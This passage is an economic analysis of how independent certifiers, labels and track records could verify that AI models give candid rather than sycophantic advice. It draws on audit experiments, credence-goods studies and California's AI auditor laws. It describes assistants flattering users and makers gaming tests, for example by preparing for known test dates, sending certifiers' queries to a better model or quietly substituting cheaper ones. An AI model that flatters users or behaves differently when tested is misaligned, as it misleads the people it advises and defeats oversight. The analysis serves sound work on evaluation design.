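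Suppose a candor certifier expects 200,000 dollars in future fees from a maker if it passes the maker's assistant, and nothing if it doesn't. If somebody rechecks 20% of certificates and always detects a false pass, giving one is unprofitable only when the certifier would lose more than 1 million dollars each time it is caught. If the recheck detects only half of false passes, the loss has to exceed 2 million. If certifiers are assigned at random and paid a fixed fee, their future income doesn't depend on the verdict, so a small penalty is enough to deter false passes unless the maker offers a bribe.

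Makers could pay into a common pool in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body could assign the certifiers. Backchecks would be cheap, because a second tester can run a fresh set of cases on the same product within hours. But the Gujarat auditors measured physical quantities with standard instruments, while a candor certifier would often use an AI judge to grade thousands of answers. If the second tester uses the same judge, the two testers may agree because they make the same mistakes, and paying for agreement would reward those mistakes. Some backchecks should therefore use human graders.

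Random assignment is also worthwhile only if there are enough certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The plants there probably cut their pollution because the regulator penalized serious violations. If no regulator penalizes flattery, an honest certificate will change a maker's behavior only by influencing buyers.

### Keeping the certificate current

Makers often update their assistants after a certifier has tested them. Suppose a maker does so every month, and each update has a 5% chance of making the assistant markedly more sycophantic. If the certifier tests once a year, the chance of at least one such update between tests is 46%. If it tests every three months, the chance falls to 14%.

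Surprise tests are better still, because a maker can prepare for a date it knows. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor would visit, and Duflo and colleagues note that a plant could have run its pollution-control equipment only for the visit. A certifier that tests quarterly could instead decide at random each month, with a one-in-three chance of testing. It would still average four tests a year, but a maker that slanted its advice for six months would have a 91% chance of being tested at least once in that time.

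The maker could also serve customers something other than what the certifier tested. This need not be fraud. A provider may compress a model to save money, send easy questions to a cheaper model, or change the hidden instructions for one group of customers. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the models Meta released. At 11 services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain.

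A substitute model is harder to detect from its answers when the provider is trying to hide it. In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues studied ways to audit such substitutions and found that tests based only on the text of the answers were weak against subtle changes. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are more revealing, but many providers don't publish them. Cai and colleagues also discussed secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

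A certifier can test an assistant's candor by measuring how it behaves, without identifying the underlying model. Suppose the certified assistant fails 1% of test cases, and the maker sends one conversation in ten to a cheaper model that fails 20%. In 300 conversations, the certifier should expect about nine failures instead of three, which is enough to justify a closer look. This works only if the maker can't recognise the certifier's conversations and send them all to the better model. The certifier should therefore use ordinary customer accounts, pay for them anonymously and vary the questions.

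An evaluator working inside the maker's company could check directly what the servers are running, but she would depend on the maker for access and might come to depend on it for her next job. She would be most useful if someone other than the maker paid her and decided when to replace her. Even then, an assistant that remembers each user may behave differently after months of conversation with someone who likes praise, so the certifier should test accounts with long histories as well as new ones.

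### What the certifier publishes

Certifiers can also mislead buyers without lying, by publishing too little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose, as in Akerlof's example, that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, buyers pay a maker whatever quality they expect, and neither production nor testing costs anything. The certifier could award its label to every maker that pays. Labeled makers would then have an average quality of 1, so buyers would pay each of them 1. If buyers assume that only the worst maker would go without the label, they pay an unlabeled maker nothing, so each maker will pay almost 1 for the label. The certifier takes nearly all the income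 in the market, and buyers learn nothing about quality.

If the certifier publishes exact quality instead, only the better makers gain from certification. The certifier earns the most by charging 0.5, which makers with quality above 1 pay, for an average of 0.25 per maker in the market. The table also shows its income if it sets a pass mark at 1, and if buyers assume unlabeled makers are average.

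| What the certifier publishes | Buyers infer correctly what a missing label means | Buyers take unlabeled makers to be average |
|---|---|---|
| That the maker paid | 1.00 | 0 |
| Whether quality is above 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Exact quality | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Buyers probably treat an unlabeled product as about average. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which carried a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Higher grades increased people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. They judged unlabeled products much like those with a middle grade. A maker whose assistant would get a low grade therefore does better without a label, so under a voluntary scheme the least candid assistants would look average.

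On these figures, the certifier earns twice as much from a pass mark as from exact scores, whichever way buyers reason, although the empty label is worthless if buyers don't penalise a missing label. A certifier free to choose will therefore tend to publish only passes. *Coarse Grades* describes the same pattern in consumer goods. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use.

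Hiding the scores does more damage when makers can change their quality, as they can with candor. If the pass mark is a shading rate of 5%, a maker with a rate of 4.9% gains nothing in the market by reducing it to 0.5%. According to *Strategic certification and provision of quality (2001)*, a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide high quality than they would otherwise have, but quality stays below the level that fully informed buyers would get. *Opacity and Honest Certification (2013)* adds that if a certifier reveals almost nothing, sellers have no reason to bribe it, but they also have no reason to invest in quality. A more informative label is therefore more useful but gives makers more reason to bribe the certifier, so the rules on payment and backchecks matter more when the certifier publishes scores.

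Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, in a model where certifiers choose only how much of the truth to reveal. Competition among rating agencies seems to have worked differently, because they choose the grade itself and the seller chooses the agency. Competition is therefore likely to help buyers of AI advice only if all certifiers use the same test and makers can't hide bad results.

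### How buyers respond to labels

An honest label earns a candor premium only if buyers notice it and act on it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a label for trustworthy AI. The label increased people's trust in AI systems and their stated intention to use them, mainly by making the systems seem more competent and reliable. A label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a plain one. Seeing a labeled system also made people trust unlabeled systems less, so going without a label may carry some penalty.

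These experiments measured what people said they would do, and the 128 people in the first one were a convenience sample recruited through social media and direct messages. The experiments also did not test whether buyers can tell a deserved label from an undeserved one. In Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, broken reference links raised trust as much as working ones, and an undeserved label might well raise trust as much as a deserved one.

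Another experiment found almost no effect on trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. The first group had a robo-adviser (a program that invests on a client's behalf) and no further information. The second group's robo-adviser came with a reliable agency's certificate that its processes were unbiased. The third group learned that formal verification had proved its robo-adviser took clients' preferences into account. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

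Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, for example that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. This is far stronger evidence than a test on a few hundred cases. But neither the proof nor the certificate changed people's trust much. The median investment was 65,000 euros with the verified adviser, compared with 50,000, but this difference is only descriptive and may be due to chance. Trust depended more on whether people then learned that the investment had succeeded or failed.

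Nobody can yet verify candor in this way, because that would require a formula for whether a free-text answer matches what the assistant takes to be true. But the result should concern any certifier, since even the strongest possible evidence may not sway ordinary buyers. Tausch and colleagues mention a possible explanation from earlier research, that labels increase trust only when it is initially low. If so, a candor label will have little effect on people who already think their sycophantic assistant is objective.

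The amount of information disclosed also matters. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which some AI systems were lemons, like the bad cars in Akerlof's example. In each round, participants made a judgment, such as whether a hotel review was fake, either alone or by delegating it to one of ten AI systems. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, the latter reflecting how well it would perform beyond the data used to build it. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and another group saw both in a market where lemons were common.

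Without scores, people used AI too little when lemons (low-quality systems) were rare and too much when they were common. Showing only accuracy scores helped people avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it helped less when most systems were lemons. People chose better systems when they delegated, but they did not delegate more often.

With full disclosure, people saw both scores and avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. A candor certifier might do well to publish one or two scores that buyers will use and leave the full results for professional buyers. However, the experiment measured accuracy, and buyers may be less eager to use an assistant for a high candor score than for a high accuracy score.

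People will pay for some kinds of assurance. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose whether to share personal data with an AI shopping assistant. If the data leaked, a pricing program would use it to offer them a worse deal. Participants later bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round, in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak random-price procedure with real consequences. If a leak costs 20 coins and has a 30% chance of happening, the guarantee is worth 6 coins to someone who cares only about money. The average bid exceeded the value the researchers calculated this way.

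Demand for a candor guarantee is likely to be weaker than demand for a guarantee against data leaks, because many people enjoy flattery and nobody enjoys having their data leaked. The result is also limited because the label in the experiment was perfectly accurate and participants knew it.

In the same experiment, when people knew that the risk of a leak was 30%, the threat to their privacy did not deter them, and about half used the assistant. When they knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, the threat made them significantly less likely to use it. If the same holds for candor, a maker with an imperfect record might gain by publishing a certified shading rate of, say, 3%, because users would no longer have to guess the rate.

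Professional buyers are more likely to ask who is behind a label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about labels showing an AI model's performance and energy use. Their trust depended mostly on the label's usability and the credibility of its issuer. One interviewee compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The practitioners disagreed about whether makers should be able to certify their own models.

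### Does anyone certify candor?

The certification schemes described below cover safety, security and good management, but none certifies candor. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An auditor who certifies a company against it checks the company's procedures, not the answers its assistant gives.

Insurers have an interest in better tests because they pay when AI fails. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, also publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Its reliability requirements address accuracy, including errors such as invented answers, so an assistant could meet them and still tell every founder that her plan was promising.

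California now has the most detailed law on private AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 1405, in September 2026. It creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A digest of the bill on CalMatters describes rules like those for financial auditors. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or conduct an audit if a financial or business interest could be expected to impair its judgment. It also may not punish employees who report wrongdoing.

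The other bill, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations." It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, presents it as a way to assess safety risks.

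The law deals with only some of the problems that the Gujarat trial addressed. A company under assessment may pay the auditor at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still choose its auditor and switch to a different one next time. The law doesn't provide for random assignment, payment from a pool or backchecks. It does require the agency to write procedures for suspending auditors who have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings, a penalty that Gujarat's regulator also had under the old system.

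The public may not see much of the audit results. Designated auditors must report each year on their standards, methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their verdicts on particular systems. The agency must also state that its criteria aren't an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, so a maker has some reason to get one even if its customers never hear about it.

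An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards based on state law and advanced safety standards based on best practice, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law instead leaves the agency to identify standards with the help of working groups.

The law doesn't define which risks an auditor may assess, and each applicant must list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An auditor could therefore propose to test candor with paired prompts and planted flaws, and a consumer group could ask the agency to recognise these tests as a standard. The agency must consider whether an applicant can identify suitable metrics, so a candor test with a published method and a known error rate would have a better chance than a general promise to check for honesty.

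## Track records and reputation

A certificate describes an assistant as it was on the day of the test. A maker's reputation, meaning what buyers believe about it from its past conduct, could cover the months between tests, and it needs no certifier. But a reputation keeps a maker candid only if losing it would cost more than the maker earns by shading its assistant's advice.

### The premium that keeps a maker candid

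Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that sellers keep promises of quality that no court will enforce because buyers pay them more than good quality costs, and leave if the quality turns out to be bad. A seller who cheats saves money for a while but loses the extra income on every later sale.

Suppose buyers pay a premium of p per user a month for an assistant they believe is candid. Shading its advice would earn the maker a further g a month, through lower costs or fewer cancelled subscriptions. Each month, buyers have a chance d of discovering the shading, after which the maker loses both p and g for good. The maker discounts future income at a rate of r a month.

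A candid maker earns p every month, which is worth p/r today. A shading maker earns p + g until buyers find out, which is worth (p + g)/(r + d). Candor pays when p/r ≥ (p + g)/(r + d), which simplifies to **p ≥ g × r/d**.

With g at $2 and r at 1%, the premium must be $0.40 if the detection rate is 5% a month. At that premium, candor is worth 0.40/0.01 = $40 per user and shading is worth 2.40/0.06 = $40, so the maker is indifferent between the two. If the detection rate is 0.1% a month, the premium must be $20, which would double the price of a $20 subscription.

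The formula rests on assumptions that favor candor, and the table shows what happens when each one fails.

| Change in the assumptions | Premium at d = 5% | Premium at d = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.40 | $20 |
| Users who like flattery stay, so the maker keeps its $2 gain after discovery | $2.40 | $22 |
| Buyers wrongly accuse a candid maker with a chance of 0.05% a month | $0.42 | $42 |
| The maker may soon run out of money, so it discounts by 5% a month | $2.00 | $100 |
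| Buyers forgive after six months | $6.90 | $345 |

The flattery row probably matters most for personal advice. If discovery doesn't drive away the users who enjoy being agreed with, the premium needed to sustain candor must be at least as large as the gain from shading, however good the detection. The prospects are better for professional users, who would pay an average of $6 a month more for candor in the invented bids used earlier. On the original assumptions, that would be enough at a detection rate of one in 300 a month.

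Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, pointed out that a new seller can't charge a premium for quality until buyers have learned its quality, so it must sell at a loss at first and recover that loss from the later premium. A premium of $0.40 a month makes a good reputation worth $40 per user, so a new seller could afford to lose up to $40 per user while earning one.

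### When reputation punishes candor

So far, buyers punish only makers that shade. In several economic models, an honest adviser gives bad advice in order to look honest.

Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) models a mechanic whose customers need either a new engine or a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, and a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists know which repairs he did for earlier customers but not which repairs those customers needed. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and one mechanic in ten is bad. After three new engines in a row, the chance that a mechanic is bad rises from 10% to 47%. If motorists stay away once that chance passes 40%, an honest mechanic who has just replaced two engines will give the next car a tune-up whatever it needs. The tune-up proves he is honest, because a bad mechanic never does one. Motorists can foresee this,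 so they may stop hiring even honest mechanics.

Reputation could also discourage an assistant from telling users to see a lawyer. Some makers might have their assistants say this to everyone, to protect themselves from legal claims. Review readers learn how often an assistant refers users to lawyers, but not how often those users needed one, so they may mistake a candid assistant's referrals for self-protection. Its maker then has a reason to cut back on referrals, and a founder with a dangerous lease may hear that it looks fine. Users wary of flattery create the opposite pressure. If they distrust any assistant that approves several plans in a row, a maker can protect its reputation by training the assistant to find fault with sound plans.

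The adviser in Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) is unbiased, but the person she advises isn't sure of that. She wants him to listen to her next time, so she avoids recommending what a biased adviser would recommend, even when it is right. Suppose an assistant's maker sells the accounting package that is best for the founder. Recommending it would look like steering, so a maker concerned about its reputation might have the assistant recommend a rival's package instead, leaving the founder with worse software but more trust in the assistant.

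Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), explain why news firms slant their reports toward what readers already believe, even when readers want only accuracy. Their model also produces sycophancy when applied to an AI assistant. Suppose a founder is 70% sure that her second shop would succeed, and that half of all assistants are excellent and always right, while the other half are mediocre and right 80% of the time. She would expect an excellent assistant to approve the shop 70% of the time and a mediocre one 62%. An approval therefore raises her estimate of the chance that her assistant is excellent from 50% to 53%, while a rejection lowers it to 44%. She reasons correctly and doesn't want flattery, but she still thinks less of an assistant that disagrees with her.

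Now suppose a mediocre assistant's analysis goes against the shop. If the founder never learns the truth, approving the shop does more for the assistant's reputation. If she always learns it, rejecting the shop does more, because the analysis is right 63% of the time and an approval that proves wrong would show that the assistant isn't excellent. On these figures, and if she takes its answers at face value, candor is better for its reputation only when she has more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. The chance would be well above that for advice that users can check at once, but probably below it for advice that only an expert can check. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise found that firms slant less when readers are more likely to learn the facts later.

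The claim that reputation can do harm has more support in theory than in evidence. Grosskopf and Sarin tested it in a 2010 laboratory experiment with long-lived sellers, some friendly to buyers and some not, whose past actions buyers could sometimes see. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, reputation helped less than theory predicted but did hardly any harm. Kerschbamer and Sutter caution that information passed unusually smoothly in that experiment, where a computer simulated part of the market, so the result may not hold in noisier settings.

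### Reputation in the field

Henry Schneider's 2012 study of American garages is the pioneering field experiment on reputation in a credence-goods market. He prepared a car with a loose battery cable, low coolant and a missing tail light, and made 91 undercover visits. On some visits he said he was moving away and had boxes in the back of the car. On others he gave a nearby address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that the mechanics missed at least one of the planted defects in about 80% of cases and did completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%.

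The prospect of repeat business did not affect the defects mechanics found, the repairs they recommended or the price of those repairs. It affected only the diagnosis fee, which averaged $37.70 for a prospective regular and $59.75 for a one-time customer. The mechanics seem to have competed for future business on the part of the service the customer could judge. The makers of AI assistants can likewise compete on price, speed and manner, which users can judge.

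German data provide slightly more evidence that reputation limits overcharging. Rasch and Waibel found that garages within 1.5 kilometers of a highway exit, which see more one-time customers, overcharged more often than garages farther away. Garages in a critical financial situation also overcharged more often, which is consistent with the formula if firms that may not survive discount the future heavily. These are correlations, and highway garages may differ in other ways.

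Online ratings helped predict repair prices in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023). Undercover customers took identical laptops with loosened memory modules to 58 repair shops in Berlin, all of which fixed the laptop. Shops with above-median ratings charged €43.48 on average and those with below-median ratings charged €59.52, a difference that was just significant in a one-sided test. In an earlier round in other cities, poorly rated shops charged especially high prices when the customer came in with a wrong guess about the fault. Bad ratings therefore seem to indicate that a shop exploits uninformed customers, not only that it is expensive.

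It is surprising that highly rated repair shops were more honest, because customers can't tell whether a shop overcharged them. To find out what the ratings were based on, two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews. Comments about unfriendliness and failed repairs best predicted the number of stars, and price mattered less. Friendly, competent shops also happened to be the honest ones. That link may well not hold for AI assistants, because agreeableness is one reason users rate an assistant highly, and sycophancy takes the form of agreeableness.

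The reviews were useful only when filtered. Yelp's software recommends the reviews it classifies as reliable, which were 23% of the total for these shops. Positive recommended reviews were associated with lower prices and negative ones with higher prices, but positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend were associated with higher prices. Of these, 76% gave five stars, compared with 54% of the recommended ones.

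A strong reputation incentive can reward the wrong behavior. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) studied California's emissions tests, which private garages carry out on most cars every two years. A comparison with state officials' roadside tests of other cars showed that private inspectors had cut the share of failures from about 40% to about 20%. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

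A driver gains almost nothing from an emissions repair, so a lenient inspector serves him well at the public's expense. The founder is different because she bears the loss if a lenient review misses a flaw in her forecast. But if her goal is a forecast that the bank will accept, she may shop for an assistant much as the drivers shopped for garages.

Hubbard attributes the strong incentives to low switching costs and to drivers' belief that garages differ widely and that even their own garage might not act in their interest. He suggests that lowering switching costs or encouraging scepticism might improve other expert markets. Users of AI assistants can already switch easily, so they mainly lack scepticism.

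Punishment is also weaker in practice than the formula assumes. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Egan, Matvos and Seru examined the records of all American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly seven in ten offenders were still advising clients a year later. Those who were rehired tended to join firms with worse records, and misconduct was concentrated at firms serving ordinary households. A public register of misconduct existed throughout, so publishing a record doesn't ensure that the most vulnerable customers will use it.

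### Reputation and price competition

Price competition can weaken reputation. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) ran the standard market without liability or verifiability, with 320 participants. Some groups had fixed prices of 4 and 8, which gave sellers a profit of 2 on either service. In the other groups, sellers set their own prices. Some buyers saw only how sellers had treated them, while others saw how sellers had treated every buyer. The table covers the first nine of the 16 rounds, when theory predicted that a good reputation would still be worth keeping.

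| | Own history: undertreated / overcharged | Everyone's history: undertreated / overcharged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices | 31% / 71% | 24% / 41% |
| Price competition | 58% / 78% | 63% / 87% |

Sellers undertreated buyers about twice as often when they competed on price. After a seller first undertreated someone, his average price for the costly service fell from 7.30 to 6.04, and buyers returned for the lower price. Competition reduced the margins that make a good reputation valuable, as a smaller p does in the formula.

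Showing buyers everyone's history had no significant effect on undertreatment. It seemed to reduce overcharging under fixed prices and increase it under competition, though both differences were only weakly significant. The benefit under fixed prices disappeared when Mimra and colleagues repeated the test at prices of 3 and 7, which cut the seller's margin from 2 to 1. A public record therefore works best when sellers have a larger margin to lose, and free assistants may have little.

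### Reputation among AI buyers

Some people will let an AI agent choose their adviser, and the agent could in principle have a better memory than they do. Erlei and Meub ran 16-round markets with GPT-5.1 buyers and varied whether the buyers could recognize a seller between rounds. Each buyer saw only its own history. The table shows the share of possible gains that these markets realized, alongside human figures from the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues in which sellers also competed.

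| Sellers | No rules: sellers anonymous / recognizable | Verifiability: sellers anonymous / recognizable |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 13% / 14% | 34% / 46% |
| AI with no stated objective | 47% / 78% | 9% / 50% |
| AI maximizing its own payoff | 50% / 19% | 20% / 35% |
| AI told to care only about fairness | 89% / 85% | 75% / 83% |
| AI maximizing the total payoff | 87% / 85% | 95% / 84% |

Reputation had no consistent effect. It helped a lot when AI sellers had no stated objective, and it hurt the most when selfish sellers faced no rules. In that case, the four buyers in a market earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognize sellers and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 by staying out.

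The AI buyers could have used their histories to avoid sellers who had cheated them, but they kept returning once prices were low enough. An active seller also typically served about three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half in the human markets, so a seller who cheated could reach most of the market by charging a low price.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each combination, using a single model. They didn't test public histories, so their results can't show how agents would respond to a published record. Still, someone who sends an agent to find an adviser should tell it what counts as a failure and when to leave one, because it may not work this out from its own losses.

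### Building a usable record

An assistant's great advantage over a mechanic is that it advises many people, who can pool what they learn. Suppose each user has only one chance in 100,000 a month of finding convincing evidence of shading. If each user could punish the maker only by cancelling her own subscription, the necessary premium would be $2,000 a month. If 10,000 users report to a common record and one proven case convinces them all, the chance of detection rises to 9.5% a month and the necessary premium falls to $0.21. In practice one case rarely convinces everybody, so the record must contain evidence that stands up to the maker's objections.

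Forecasts provide the best evidence. The maker should file every forecast with an outside body before anyone knows the outcome, along with who will judge the result and how. To protect users' privacy, it can publish only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. Once the forecasts resolve, it can give the file to an auditor to score for calibration. A recession could throw off thousands of forecasts at once, so the auditor should also score a simple baseline on the same questions, such as the average success rate for similar shops. A shock that affects both has less effect on the gap between their scores.

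The file must contain what the assistant told its real users, since a neutral tester may have heard a more candid figure.

If a founder takes an assistant's advice not to open a shop, its track record can't show whether the shop would have failed. Suppose 1,000 founders ask about a new shop, and 400 of the shops would succeed. One assistant approves 900 plans, including all 400 good ones, and 44% of those shops succeed. Another approves only the 100 safest, and 90% of them succeed. The second has a better success rate but turned away 310 founders whose shops would have done well. The record should therefore include the assistant's estimate of the chance of success for every plan, along with the outcomes for founders who went ahead against its advice. Those founders may know something the assistant didn't, so their results are only a partial check.

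Publishing only an assistant's approval rate could be harmful, because a founder who wants a yes could use it to find a lenient assistant. California's regulators kept individual garages' failure rates private, presumably because drivers would have used them in the same way. The success rate of approved plans is less useful for finding a lenient assistant.

A record of recommendations should also show whether users needed them, since the mechanic's customers distrusted him only because they couldn't tell whether they needed what he recommended. An independent lawyer could review a random sample of 300 leases a year. At $300 per lease, the reviews would cost $90,000 a year, or 90 cents for each of 100,000 subscribers. The maker would have less reason to suppress justified referrals, because the reviews would show that they were justified.

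Published corrections are harder to interpret. A maker that publishes few corrections may make few errors, or it may not look for them. An auditor can estimate how many errors remain by independently searching the same sample of answers. Suppose the maker finds 40 errors, the auditor finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The auditor caught half of the maker's 40, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors, so the total is about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. If only five errors had overlapped, the estimated total would be 240. This method assumes that no error is harder to find than any other. If both searchers tend to miss the same errors, such as omissions, the true total is higher than the estimate.

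### New versions and instant ratings

Makers replace their models often, and each new version lets them start again with a clean record. If buyers forget the old version's failures after six months, the premium needed at a 5% detection rate rises from $0.40 to $6.90. The record should therefore belong to the maker and carry over to each new version, with every entry marked by version so that auditors can tell the versions apart. The maker should also run the old and new versions on the same live questions for a month or two before the switch. Testing the new version on old questions is not a substitute, because its training data may include the answers.

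A large number of users can make up for frequent model replacement only if outcomes arrive quickly. A human adviser who makes four forecasts a year for each of 50 clients produces 200 a year. An assistant whose users receive 5,000 forecasts a month would match this in little more than a day. If each forecast takes three months to resolve and the maker replaces the model after six, about 15,000 forecasts will have resolved while the model is still in use. If each takes two years, none will have, and buyers can judge only the maker's general habits. So an assistant's record on next quarter's sales may be excellent evidence, but its record on pensions or careers will always describe a model no longer in use.

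Thumbs-up ratings are immediate and cost almost nothing to collect, but they can rank a sycophantic assistant above a candid one. Suppose 30 of every 100 business plans have a serious flaw, and users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when the assistant approves their plan and 60% when it finds a flaw. A candid assistant that catches 24 of the 30 flaws and never faults a sound plan gets a thumbs-up from about 83 users in 100, while a sycophantic one that approves every plan gets 90.

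The maker could ask the same users again a year later. Suppose 90% of those with sound plans are still satisfied, along with 80% of those whose plans had a flaw the assistant caught and 20% of those whose plans had a flaw it missed. The candid assistant still scores about 83, but the sycophantic one falls to 69. An outside body should run the survey, since a maker could choose whom to ask. The Berlin reviews suggest that it should accept answers only from verified users. Asking again works only where flaws come to light within the year, and a novelist whose assistant praised a weak book may be just as pleased with the praise a year later.
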